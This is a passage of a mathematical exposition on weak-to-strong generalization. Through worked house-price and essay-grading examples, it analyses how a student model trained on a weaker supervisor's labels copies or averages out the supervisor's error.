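Charikar and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data in which the target was a linear function of the 16 outputs of a random five-layer network. They trained linear layers on frozen features for 100 such tasks, with 2,000 labels each. The weak model's features came from a smaller or more heavily distorted network than the strong model's. The gain was "more or less exactly the misfit", although the theorem guarantees only that the gain is at least as large as the misfit. The Pythagorean theorem predicts this equality for linear layers, so the experiment mostly confirms that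 2,000 labels and slightly imperfect student features come close to the ideal case.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to other measures of error, including those for classification, but still requires a convex set. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) does not require the set to be convex or to contain the target. Its bound has an extra term, which would be zero or negative if the set were convex.

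### When the target lies partly outside the student's span

The assumption about the target carries much of the weight. Without it, the leftover $Qg = Qf + Qe$ contains a piece of the target as well as the discarded error. For a linear student with unlimited labels, Li and Cai's formulas give

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\,\langle Qf,\, Qg\rangle .$$

Two house-price students both have a misfit of 1, but the correction makes their gains differ. The first has both features and recovers the target despite its supervisor's error of $uv$, so its gain is 1. The second has only the size feature. Its supervisor matches the target exactly, but the student learns $2u$ and loses the station effect, so its gain is $-1$.

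Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal by swapping the roles of their two synthetic models. When the model with better features supervised the one with worse features, the plots of gain against misfit were mirror images of the originals, and the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. They got a similar result without the swap by cutting the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer network then learned worse features than the two-layer one, so the nominally strong student did worse than its supervisor. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should depend on the quality of a model's features and not just on its expressive power.

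Their version of the theorem for imperfect students adds a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon = \|Qf\|^2$ in a linear model, and terms that vanish as the number of weak labels grows. Because of the square root, even a small imperfection can noticeably reduce the gain. The correction $2\langle Qf, Qg\rangle$ can be as large as $2\sqrt{\varepsilon \times \text{misfit}}$, so a student that misses only 0.01 of the target's mean square can have a gain as low as 0.8 when its misfit is 1.

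### The permanent cost of what the supervisor misses

The misfit compares the student with its supervisor. One can also compare it with the same student trained on true labels, to see how much the weak labels cost. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues do this for a supervisor that has reached its best fit $g^*$, so that all of its error is misspecification error. Their Lemma 2 states that the two students are identical if and only if

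$$P(f - g^*) = 0 .$$

Otherwise the student trained on weak labels has the larger error, and the difference is

$$\|Pg^* - f\|^2 - \|Pf - f\|^2 = \|P(f - g^*)\|^2 ,$$

however many weak labels it receives. (Wu and colleagues state half this amount because they define every error with a factor of one half.) The lemma follows from the projection rule. The error is $e = g^* - f$, and taking away $\|Qf\|^2$, the error of the student trained on true labels, leaves the copied part.

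The difference $f - g^*$ is the part of the target that the supervisor misses, and missing it harms the student if the student can express any of it. Wu and colleagues describe the supervisor as "blind" to such parts of the target and the student as handicapped by that blindness.

A fixed supervisor error can raise the student's error by only part of its own size. Suppose the size-only supervisor has reached $g^* = 2u$, so it misses $v$. The student has the size feature and a second feature $b$, which is $+1$ for houses near a bus stop and $-1$ for the others. It agrees with the station feature $v$ for 80% of houses, regardless of size, so the average product of $b$ and $v$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. From true labels the student would learn $2u + 0.6b$, with an error of $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. From the weak labels it learns $2u$, with an error of 1. The weak labels permanently raise the student's error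 by 0.36, the mean square of $0.6b$, which is the part of $v$ that the student could have captured.

If the supervisor has reached its best fit, a student whose span lies inside the supervisor's span copies none of the supervisor's error. That error is orthogonal to the supervisor's span, and so to any smaller span within it. A smaller student trained on the supervisor's predictions therefore reaches the same fit as it would with the true labels.

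A student that copies part of its supervisor's error can still beat the supervisor. For example, suppose a student's only feature is an old sale price that is exactly proportional to the target $2u + v$. The closest multiple of this feature to the supervisor's $2u$ is $0.8(2u + v)$, so the student's error is $0.2^2 \times 5 = 0.2$, compared with 1 for the supervisor and zero for the same student trained on true labels. The student has no more features than its supervisor, but it does better because its one feature can represent the target and cannot represent the supervisor's function.

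Wu and colleagues' guarantee that students outperform weak supervisors assumes that both models can fully express the target, so it does not cover cases like this one. Under that assumption, the permanent error is zero, and the student's advantage comes entirely from filtering out noise in the supervisor's training.

Xue and colleagues arrive at a similar condition for models trained on finite data. They measure the prediction gap, the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on true labels. With unlimited labels and no penalty, this gap is $\|Pe\|^2$. In their analysis, it depends on how much the student's main feature directions overlap with what the supervisor's main feature directions do not cover. The main directions are, roughly, those the training sample represents reliably.

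When the penalty on the weights is small and the features are well behaved, they find that the student's error is approximately the prediction gap plus the error of the model trained on true labels. In general, only a weaker bound holds: the square root of the student's error is at most the sum of the square roots of those two terms. If the gap is 0.09 and the model trained on true labels has an error of 0.16, the approximation gives 0.25 for the student, while the general bound is $(0.3 + 0.4)^2 = 0.49$.

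### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

A supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness, because only the part of its error that the student copies matters. A student with both house features still learns the target perfectly if its supervisor's error is $2uv$ instead of $uv$, even though that supervisor's mean squared error is 4, four times that of the size-only supervisor.

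Li and Cai extend the projection rule to students that learn from several supervisors at once. Let supervisor $j$ have the error $e_j$ and let each training label be a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. The student's exact mean squared error is then

$$\|Qf\|^2 + \sum_{j,k} w_j w_k\,\langle Pe_j,\, Pe_k\rangle .$$

Without the condition on the weights, the average would also rescale the target. The double sum is the mean square of the copied part of the averaged error, so different supervisors' copied parts can cancel when they point in opposite directions. The parts of their errors outside the student's span do not affect the result.

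Their example with average error 5 needs only two orthogonal directions, one inside the student's span and one outside it. The target has a component outside the span with mean square 2, so even a student trained on true labels would have an error of 2. Supervisor A has a squared error of 8 and supervisor B a squared error of 2, and a separate student learns from each. The supervisors have these same squared errors in both cases below, but their errors point in different directions.

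| Case | Supervisor | Where its error lies | Supervisor's error | Copied part | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large error outside the span | A | Outside | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| | B | Inside | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Average | | 5 | 1 | **3** |
| Large error inside the span | A | Inside | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| | B | Outside | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Average | | 5 | 4 | **6** |

For a single student trained on the equal-weight average of A and B, the formula gives an error of $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$ when the large error lies outside the span and $2 + 2 = 4$ when it lies inside. The averaged labels have an error of 2.5 in both cases.

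Knowing how the supervisors' errors relate to each other is not enough to determine the student's error either. Li and Cai fix the mean square of every supervisor's error and the average product of every pair. If there are enough dimensions inside and outside the span, the student's error can still be anything from $\|Qf\|^2$, when the student inherits none of the error in the averaged labels, to $\|Qf\|^2$ plus that error, when it inherits all of it.

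It is less clear how often accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value in practice. In a set of synthetic supervisors that Li and Cai constructed, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Their experiments include no real models.

### Why a student can end up worse than its supervisor

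The gain $\|Qe\|^2 - \|Qf\|^2$ is negative when the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express is smaller in norm than the part of the target it cannot express. If the student can express the target, $Qf$ is zero and the student does at least as well as its supervisor. If it can express the supervisor's function, it copies that function and the gain is zero. The student can therefore do worse than its supervisor only when both functions lie partly outside its span, and then by at most $\|Qf\|^2$.

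A student can do worse than its supervisor even when it would do better if both were trained on true labels. Suppose the supervisor's only input is whether a house is near a station ($v$) and the student's only input is the house's size ($u$). From unlimited true labels, the supervisor learns $v$, with an error of 4, and the student would learn $2u$, with an error of 1. But the supervisor's labels are $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time for large and small houses alike, so a student trained on them learns to predict zero for every house, with an error of 5. The supervisor's entire error, $-2u$, lies in the student's span, so the student copies all of it and adds an error of 1 because it lacks $v$.

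In the table, the student of supervisor A goes from 8 to 10 in the same way, although true labels would have brought it down to 2.

All of this concerns a student that fits the weak labels by plain least squares. Penalties on large weights and early stopping replace the projection $P$ with some other linear operation $T$, and Li and Cai show that the student's error is then

$$\|f - Tf\|^2 + \|Te\|^2 - 2\,\langle Te,\, f - Tf\rangle .$$

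The last term disappears for all targets and all errors only if $T$ is a projection. When it doesn't disappear, it can reduce the student's error. If training halves every weight, a supervisor that doubles every true price produces a perfect student, while a student trained on true labels predicts half of each price. Misspecified supervisors tend to err in the other direction, because their labels already vary too little. A student with both house features that halves its weights learns $u + 0.5v$ from true labels, with an error of 1.25. From the size-only supervisor's labels $2u$ it learns $u$, with an error of 2. The copied part, $-0.5v$, accounts for 0.25 of the increase, and the last term accounts for the other 0.5.

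## The part of a fixed error that averages out like noise

This part of the error has no effect on the student when weak labels are unlimited, but with a finite number $N$ it shifts the student's weights slightly. The size of the shift depends on $N$ and on which inputs the labels cover. Throughout this section, the student has $d$ features, $N > d$ labels and no penalty on its weights.

Write $r = Qg$ for the leftover, the part of the supervisor's function outside the student's span. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the projection $Pg$, which the student would learn from unlimited labels. Each weak label is then $g(x_j) = \phi_j^\top\theta^* + r_j$, where $\phi_j$ is the student's feature vector for input $x_j$ and $r_j = r(x_j)$. Putting these labels into the least-squares formula gives

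$$\theta_s - \theta^* = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^N \phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_{j=1}^N \phi_j r_j .$$

Only the last sum can move the student away from $\theta^*$. Over all possible inputs, the product $\phi r$ averages to zero, because the leftover $r$ is orthogonal to every feature. Over $N$ random inputs, its average is usually a little above or below zero, because the function $r$ is fixed but the inputs the student trains on are random.

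If the supervisor is $g = 2.3u + 0.8v + 0.5uv$ and the student has the features $u$ and $v$, the leftover is $0.5uv$. Multiplying it by the size feature $u$ gives $0.5v$, because $u^2 = 1$. If 106 of 200 random houses are near a station and 94 are not, this product averages $0.5 \times 12/200 = 0.03$, and the student's size weight is about 2.33 instead of 2.3. In another sample it might be about 2.28. On average over samples, the leftover adds about 0.0025 to the student's squared error, far less than the 0.13 from the copied part.

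### The exact result for Gaussian features

Suppose the student's features are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and the leftover is independent of them, with mean zero and variance $v$. A fixed function of the input can be independent of the features because an input usually contains more information than the features record. The supervisor's prices might depend on a house's garden, for example, while the student's features carry no information about gardens. (The errors with a sign set by a hash of the address were of this kind.)

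The features $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}\phi$ have unit variance and are uncorrelated, and using them in place of $\phi$ doesn't change the student's predictions. Let $Z$ be the matrix with rows $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and let $\delta = (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top r$ be the shift in the student's weights on these new features. The mean squared difference between the student and $Pg$ on new inputs is $|\delta|^2$.

Now hold the student's features fixed and average over the leftover. Its values on different inputs are independent of each other, so the average of $rr^\top$ is $v$ times the identity matrix, and

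$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\delta|^2 \,\big|\, Z\big] = v\,\operatorname{tr}\big[(Z^\top Z)^{-1}\big] .$$

Each diagonal entry of the inverse is one divided by a squared length. The length belongs to the part of one column of $Z$ that the other $d-1$ columns cannot reproduce. A column consists of $N$ independent standard normal numbers, and removing $d-1$ directions leaves $N-d+1$, so the squared length is a sum of $N-d+1$ squared standard normals. The reciprocal of a sum of $k$ such squares averages $1/(k-2)$, which here is $1/(N-d-1)$. Adding up the $d$ diagonal entries gives

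$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s - Pg\|^2 = v\,\frac{d}{N-d-1} \qquad \text{for } N \ge d+2 .$$

*An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) uses the same expected trace to bound the error of a different estimator.

The derivation uses only the variance of the $r_j$ and their independence from the features and from each other, so independent label noise with the same variance $v$ adds exactly the same error. With 10 features, either one adds $0.1v$ for 111 labels and $0.01v$ for 1,011 labels. The added error is large when labels barely outnumber features, and with 13 labels it is $5v$.

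In the earlier formula for the supervisor's expected error, the same fraction multiplies the sum of the label noise variance and the misspecification error. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an equivalent formula for a linear model fitted on only some of the relevant Gaussian features. It is exact at finite sample sizes, and they credit it to Breiman and Freedman (1983).

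The shift $\delta$ averages to zero, so it adds to the errors from the previous section without a cross term:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s - f\|^2 = \|Qf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2 + v\,\frac{d}{N-d-1} .$$

If the student can express the target, $v$ equals $\|Qe\|^2$, the part of the supervisor's error that the student drops. The student's expected gain is $v\,(1 - d/(N-d-1))$, which is positive only if $N > 2d + 1$. A student with 1,000 features therefore needs more than 2,001 weak labels to beat its supervisor on average, even if it copies little of the error. The expected misfit is $v\,(1 + d/(N-d-1))$, so gain and misfit become equal only in the limit where $d/(N-d-1)$ goes to 0. With 10 features and 111 labels, they are $0.9v$ and $1.1v$.

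### Unseen features as extra noise

The leftover also acts as noise without Gaussian features if the numbers of labels and features are both large. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, study labels of the form

$$y = x^\top\beta + w^\top\theta + \epsilon$$

where the model sees the features $x$ but not the features $w$. For a student, $y$ is the weak label, $w$ holds whatever the supervisor uses and the student lacks, and $\epsilon$ is zero. Hastie and colleagues call the model misspecified because it lacks $w$, so here the word refers to the student, not to the supervisor.

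Let all entries of $x$ and $w$ be independent with mean zero and variance 1. Let $S = \|\beta\|^2 + \|\theta\|^2$ be the total strength of the signal and $\kappa$ the share of it that the seen features carry. If $N$ and $d$ grow while their ratio $\gamma = d/N$ approaches a limit below 1, the error in predicting $x^\top\beta + w^\top\theta$ approaches

$$\underbrace{S(1-\kappa)}_{\text{misspecification bias}} + \underbrace{S(1-\kappa)\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{misspecification variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{variance from label noise}} .$$

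The misspecification variance follows from the earlier result with $v = S(1-\kappa)$, since $d/(N-d-1)$ tends to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $S = 5$, $\kappa = 0.8$, five labels per feature and no label noise, the bias is 1 and the misspecification variance is 0.25. The number of unseen features has no effect and may be infinite.

Hastie and colleagues show that if the seen and unseen features are correlated but jointly Gaussian, the effect of the unseen features splits into a part that is linear in the seen features and a part that acts as independent noise. Suppose the student has one feature $x$ and the supervisor's label is an unseen feature $w$, both with variance 1 and with correlation 0.6. Then $w = 0.6x + \tilde\epsilon$, where $\tilde\epsilon$ is independent of $x$ and has variance $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. With unlimited labels, the student learns $0.6x$, and $\tilde\epsilon$ acts exactly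 like label noise.

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues reach their effective noise variance by following stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the current weights and the best ones, and let $\alpha$ be the step size. For labels with leftover $r$ and noise $\epsilon$, the update is

$$\Delta_t = (I - \alpha\,\phi_t\phi_t^\top)\,\Delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\phi_t\,(r_t + \epsilon_t) .$$

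The leftover error and the label noise enter at the same place, and neither shifts the weights on average, so their mean squares add in the effective noise variance.

In this view, a teacher can help a less capable student by removing leftover from the labels. Wu and colleagues prove that a student with only a subset of the teacher's feature directions can learn more from unlimited teacher labels than from the true labels on which the teacher trained. The part of the true labels that the student cannot express acts as noise, and the teacher has already removed much of it. In an extreme case with house prices, a student with only the size feature learns $2u$ exactly from one label by a supervisor that always predicts $2u$, because the label has no leftover. If the student instead trains on 10 random houses with true prices $2u + v$, its weight has variance $1/10$, so its expected error is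 1.1 instead of 1.

### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Furtlehner (2022), in *Free Dynamics of Feature Learning Processes*, counts the unseen part of a signal as additional noise whenever it is uncorrelated with the part the model sees. This is correct for jointly Gaussian variables, which are independent if they are uncorrelated. In general, the unseen part is guaranteed only to be uncorrelated with the features, and its size can still depend on them.

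Plassier, Portier and Segers (2020), in *Risk bounds when learning infinitely many response functions by ordinary linear regression*, derive what happens without independence. They study cheap approximations to slow computer programs, where the labels contain no noise at all, as for a student that learns from a trained supervisor. For large $N$ the average of $zz^\top$ over the sample is close to the identity, so the shift in the weights is approximately $\delta \approx \frac1N\sum_j z_j r_j$. Its squared length is a double sum over pairs of labels. Pairs of different labels contribute zero on average, because $zr$ has mean zero, and the remaining $N$ terms give

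$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s - Pg\|^2 \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r^2\,\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi\,\big] .$$

The factor $q = \phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$ is the leverage of an input, which measures how strongly its label can pull on the fitted weights. Its average is always $d$. The right-hand side therefore equals

$$\frac{v\,d + \operatorname{Cov}(r^2, q)}{N} ,$$

where $v$ now stands for the mean square of $r$. Independent label noise gives $vd/N$. The leftover does the same damage, to leading order, if and only if its square is uncorrelated with the leverage. It does more damage if it is large where the leverage is high, and less if it is large where the leverage is low.

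Let the student have a single feature $x$ with a standard normal distribution and let the leftover be $x^2 - 1$. The two are uncorrelated, since $\mathbb{E}[x(x^2-1)] = \mathbb{E}[x^3] - \mathbb{E}[x] = 0$, although $x$ determines the leftover completely. The even moments of $x$ are $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$, $\mathbb{E}[x^4] = 3$ and $\mathbb{E}[x^6] = 15$, so the leftover has variance $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$. The leverage is $x^2$, which gives

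$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^2-1)^2x^2\big] = 15 - 6 + 1 = 10 .$$

With 1,000 labels, the leftover adds about 0.010 to the student's error, while noise of variance 2 adds about 0.002, so the student needs five times as many labels to average out the leftover equally well. This is because the leftover is largest for extreme inputs, which also have the most leverage. At $x = 3$, the leftover is 8 and the leverage is 9 times the average.

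The gap can be wider. For the leftover $x^3 - 3x$, a Hermite polynomial, the factor is 7. It rises by 2 with each further degree of Hermite polynomial, so it has no upper limit.

A leftover can also average out faster than noise. Suppose $x$ is a house's standardized size and the supervisor prices every house within one standard deviation of the average size too high by 1. This leftover is uncorrelated with $x$ by symmetry. Its mean square is 0.68, the share of such houses, but the average of $r^2x^2$ is only 0.20, because these houses have low leverage. The student needs about 29 labels to average out this leftover as well as it would average out noise of the same mean square with 100 labels. If a supervisor errs only on inputs where all the student's features are zero, the leftover never affects the weights.

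| Student's features | Leftover | $vd$ (noise of the same size) | Average of $r^2 q$ | Labels needed, relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ | $0.5uv$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x$ | $x^2 - 1$ | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| $x$ | $x^3 - 3x$ | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| $x$ | 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

In the house example with features $u$ and $v$, the leftover $0.5uv$ is completely determined by the features, but it adds as much error as independent noise would because every house has the same leverage, $u^2 + v^2 = 2$.

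Buja and colleagues show that the ratio between the true variance of a weight and the variance that standard theory predicts can take any value from zero to infinity. In data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, they found that the variance of a slope was between about a third and 3.4 times what the standard formula gave, depending on the variable. These ratios also reflect ordinary noise that varies in size from tract to tract, so they don't isolate the leftover's effect.

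Buja and colleagues instead recommend the sandwich estimator, which replaces the single noise variance with the squared residual of each data point. It remains valid for large samples when the labels are a deterministic function of the input. In weak-to-strong training, the residuals are the differences between the weak labels and the student's predictions, so one can estimate this part of the student's error without true labels.

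### How much the distinction matters for large students

In the example with $x^2 - 1$, the student has only one feature. If it instead has $d$ independent standard normal features and the leftover is $x_1^2 - 1$, the first feature contributes 10 to the average of $r^2q$ and each of the others contributes 2. The total is $2d + 8$, compared with $2d$ for noise. The ratio is $1 + 4/d$, which falls from 5 for one feature to 1.04 for 100. The same ratio holds for every quadratic leftover when the features are Gaussian.

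This supports treating the leftover as noise when the student has many features. Hastie and colleagues appeal to a broader principle, universality: the error of a large linear model stays the same when its data are replaced with Gaussian data of the same covariance. After that replacement, uncorrelated variables are independent. They confirm the principle for features from a one-layer random network but do not expect it to hold for every data distribution.

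It can fail when some inputs have high leverage in all features at once. Suppose a student's features are much larger for long texts. A tenth of the texts are long and have 5.5 times the average leverage $d$, and the rest have half the average ($0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$). If the leftover occurs only on long texts, the student needs 5.5 times as many labels as for noise of the same mean square, however many features it has. If the leftover occurs only on short texts, the student needs half as many labels as for that noise.

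In their proof, Wu and colleagues verify only that the leftover is uncorrelated with the features, then set the covariance of the random term in each update to $\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2\Sigma$, where $\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2$ is the effective noise variance. This requires $\mathbb{E}[r^2\phi\phi^\top] = v\Sigma$, which is false in the example with $x^2 - 1$, where the left side is 10 and the right side is 2. However, their assumed limit on the features' fourth moments implies that $\mathbb{E}[r^2\phi\phi^\top]$ is at most $\psi v\Sigma$ for some constant $\psi$. The growth rates in their bounds therefore still hold if the leftover's share of the effective noise is multiplied by $\psi$, which has to be at least 5 in this example.

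### When the inputs are fixed or come from elsewhere

Everything so far relies on the student's inputs being a random sample from the distribution on which it will later make predictions. The variance of its weights has two sources, as Buja and colleagues write it:

$$\operatorname{Var}[\theta_s] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}[\theta_s \mid X]\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[\theta_s \mid X]\big] ,$$

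where $X$ stands for the student's training inputs. The first term comes from random labels and the second from random inputs. A fixed supervisor always gives the same labels for the same inputs, so the first term is zero. If the inputs are fixed as well, the student's weights do not vary at all, and the leftover produces a constant shift.

Classical regression theory often treats the inputs as fixed. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) contrasts this setting, where label noise is the only source of variance, with random inputs, where a misspecified model has additional variance. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random design analysis of ridge regression*, likewise find that the error from approximating a nonlinear target by a linear function affects the estimate only if the inputs are random. The fixed-input analysis measures error on the training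 inputs, where least squares already finds the best fit, and not on new inputs.

The constant shift on new inputs can be zero or large. For the student with the single feature $x$ and the leftover $x^2 - 1$, training inputs of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in equal numbers give products $x(x^2-1)$ of −6, 0, 0, 0 and 6. These sum to zero, so the leftover doesn't change the student's weight. If the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the products are 0, 0, 6 and 24, and the weight is too high by $30/14 \approx 2.1$. Repeating these four inputs 250 times gives 1,000 labels and the same shift. Independent label noise of variance 2 on the same 1,000 labels would move the weight by only about 0.02.

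The shift is equally permanent if the student's inputs are random but come from a different distribution than the test inputs. Suppose the supervisor is again $2.3u + 0.8v + 0.5uv$, and 75% of the student's training houses are near a station, while the test houses are evenly divided. In the training distribution $v$ averages 0.5, so the leftover is no longer orthogonal to size, because $\mathbb{E}[u \cdot 0.5uv] = 0.5\,\mathbb{E}[v] = 0.25$, and part of it becomes copied error. With unlimited labels the student learns $2.55u + 0.8v$, and its error on the test houses is $0.55^2 + 0.2^2 \approx 0.34$ instead of 0.13. If all the training houses are near a station, $uv$ equals $u$ on all of them, and the student learns $2.8u + 0.8v$, with an error of 0.68.

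Independent label noise has no such effect, because its average is zero at every input. It averages out under any input distribution that still determines all the student's weights, though perhaps more slowly. A student that can express its supervisor's function exactly also avoids the effect, because no part of the function is left unfitted. Buja and colleagues prove that the best linear fit depends on the input distribution if and only if the target function is nonlinear in the features. Their sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), generalizes this by defining a model as misspecified if its best fit changes with the distribution of the inputs.

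A small misfit during training does not rule out the problem. Buja and colleagues point out that a linear model fits almost any smooth function well over a narrow range of inputs. A student trained on such a range may therefore match its supervisor's labels closely there and still have a large misfit on the wider range where people use it.

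## A worked example and a lower limit on the copied error

One calculation with a single-feature supervisor is enough to show that the student copies part of the supervisor's error and averages out the rest. Xue and colleagues analyze such a supervisor. They also give both models many coordinates of pure noise, which let the student fit every weak label, but the errors are the same without these coordinates.

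Let the target $y$ be a standard normal variable (mean zero, variance 1) and let $\zeta$ be another one, independent of $y$. For instance, $y$ could be the quality of an essay and $\zeta$ the neatness of its handwriting. The supervisor's only feature is an overall impression that mixes the two,

$$h = \sqrt{\eta}\,y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta ,$$

which also has variance 1. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of this variance that comes from quality.

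With unlimited clean labels, the least-squares weight on $h$ is $\mathbb{E}[hy] = \sqrt{\eta}$. The supervisor therefore predicts $g = \sqrt{\eta}\,h = \eta y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta$, and its error is

$$e = g - y = -(1-\eta)\,y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta .$$

Because $y$ and $\zeta$ are independent, the mean squares of the two terms add:

$$\|e\|^2 = (1-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta) = 1 - \eta .$$

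The term with $y$ is shrinkage. A good impression may come from neat handwriting, so the best prediction of quality is less extreme than the impression. The term with $\zeta$ is the remaining reward or penalty for handwriting.

Xue and colleagues use $\eta = 0.6$ as their example, which gives $g \approx 0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. An essay one standard deviation above average in quality, with average handwriting, gets 0.6 instead of 1. An essay of average quality with handwriting one standard deviation neater than average gets 0.49 instead of 0. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from shrinkage and 0.24 from handwriting. The whole 0.4 is misspecification error, since the supervisor had unlimited clean data.

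### Four students of the same supervisor

How much of the 0.4 a student copies depends on its features.

If the student's only input is the impression $h$, a single label determines its weight, because the weak labels are exactly $0.775h$. The student then copies the supervisor and has an error of 0.4.

**Only quality $y$.** This student can express the target perfectly. With unlimited weak labels it learns $0.6y$, so it copies the shrinkage and drops the handwriting term, and its error is 0.16. With $N$ labels, $0.49\zeta$ is a leftover that is independent of the student's feature and has variance 0.24. The exact result for Gaussian features with $d = 1$ then gives an expected error of

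$$0.16 + \frac{0.24}{N-2} .$$

With three labels this equals the supervisor's own error of 0.4, and with four or more the student is better than its supervisor on average.

**Both $y$ and $\zeta$.** The supervisor's function now lies in the student's span, so two labels determine the weights, 0.6 and 0.49, and the student's error stays at 0.4 however many more labels it receives. True labels would make this student and the one with only $y$ perfect, but on weak labels, adding $\zeta$ raises the error from 0.16 to 0.4.

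**Quality $y$ and a variable related to handwriting.** Let $w$ be standard normal, independent of $y$ and jointly normal with $\zeta$, with correlation $r$. It might measure how smooth the paper is. The projection of $\zeta$ on $w$ is $rw$, so with unlimited labels the student learns $0.6y + 0.49\,r\,w$, and its error is

$$0.16 + 0.24\,r^2 .$$

Setting $r = 0$ gives the error of the student with only $y$, and $r = 1$ gives exact copying. With finitely many labels, the part of $\zeta$ that $w$ cannot express adds $0.24(1 - r^2) \times 2/(N-3)$ to the error. For $r = 0.5$, the total error is $0.22 + 0.36/(N-3)$.

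A supervisor that instead gives the correct value plus noise of variance 0.4, drawn independently for each label, produces labels exactly as accurate as the weak labels. When trained on them, a student with only $y$ has an expected error of $0.4/(N-2)$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows.

| Student's features | Error in the labels | $N = 12$ | $N = 102$ | $N = 1{,}002$ | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
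| $h$ | Supervisor's | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $y$ and $\zeta$ | Supervisor's | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $y$ and $w$, with $r = 0.5$ | Supervisor's | 0.26 | 0.2236 | 0.2204 | 0.22 |
| $y$ | Supervisor's | 0.184 | 0.1624 | 0.1602 | 0.16 |
| $y$ | Fresh noise | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0 |

Five labels with independent noise give an expected error of 0.13, which is lower than the error from any number of weak labels. Treating the supervisor's error as independent noise would put the estimate off by a factor of about 4.6 at 12 labels and 400 at 1,002.

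With only $y$, the student copies a share $(1-\eta)^2/(1-\eta) = 1-\eta$ of the supervisor's error. This share is 80% if $\eta = 0.2$ but only 10% if $\eta = 0.9$, because a poor supervisor's error is mostly shrinkage. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues define the performance gap recovered in terms of squared errors instead of accuracy. By that measure, the student recovers a share $\eta$ of the gap, here 60%.

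The same student recovers all the accuracy that the supervisor loses. Suppose a grader only has to say whether an essay is above or below average. Two standard normal variables with correlation $c$ have the same sign with probability $1 - \arccos(c)/\pi$. The supervisor's predictions have correlation $\sqrt{0.6}$ with the target, so the supervisor is right about 78% of the time. The student's prediction, $0.6y$, always has the same sign as $y$, so the student is always right. The student that also has $w$ with $r = 0.5$ is right about 88% of the time, and the student with both $y$ and $\zeta$ is right about 78%, like the supervisor.

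### The squared supervisor error as a lower limit

The copied error of 0.16 is the square of the supervisor's error of 0.4. With such a supervisor, no student that can express the target has a lower copied error on average. This follows from the relation $\langle e, f\rangle = -\|e\|^2$ between the misspecification error $e$ and the target $f$.

Let the supervisor $g$ be the best least-squares fit in its span, and let the target $f$ lie in the student's span. The projection $P$ then leaves $f$ unchanged, and one can move it from one side of an average product to the other:

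$$\langle Pe, f\rangle = \langle e, Pf\rangle = \langle e, f\rangle = -\|e\|^2 .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two functions is at most the product of their norms, so $\|e\|^2 \le \|Pe\|\,\|f\|$. Squaring and dividing gives

$$\|Pe\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\|e\|^4}{\|f\|^2} .$$

The student can express the target, so with unlimited weak labels its whole error is $\|Pe\|^2$. When both errors are measured as fractions of the target's mean square, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 10%, the student's is at least 1%, and if the supervisor's is 1%, the student's is at least 0.01%. The limit therefore matters mainly for poor supervisors.

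Equality holds if and only if $Pe$ is a multiple of the target. The student then copies only the shrinkage, as the student with only $y$ does. The student whose only feature was an old sale price also reaches the limit. Its supervisor had an error of 1 and the target's mean square was 5, so the limit is $1/5$, which equals the error of 0.2 found earlier. The student with both house features has an error of 1, far above the limit, because it can also express the size-only function that the supervisor learned.

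The limit also holds for supervisors that stop training early. For them $\langle e, f\rangle \le -\|e\|^2$, so the average product has an even larger magnitude and the same steps still apply. If training halves the weight on $h$, the supervisor predicts $0.3y + 0.245\zeta$ and has an error of 0.55. The student with only $y$ then has an error of $0.7^2 = 0.49$, above the limit of $0.55^2 \approx 0.30$.

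Independent noise has no such lower limit on the copied error because its average product with the target is zero. Noise can have a mean square of 0.4 or 400 and still have no projection on the student's span.

### Students that cannot quite express the target

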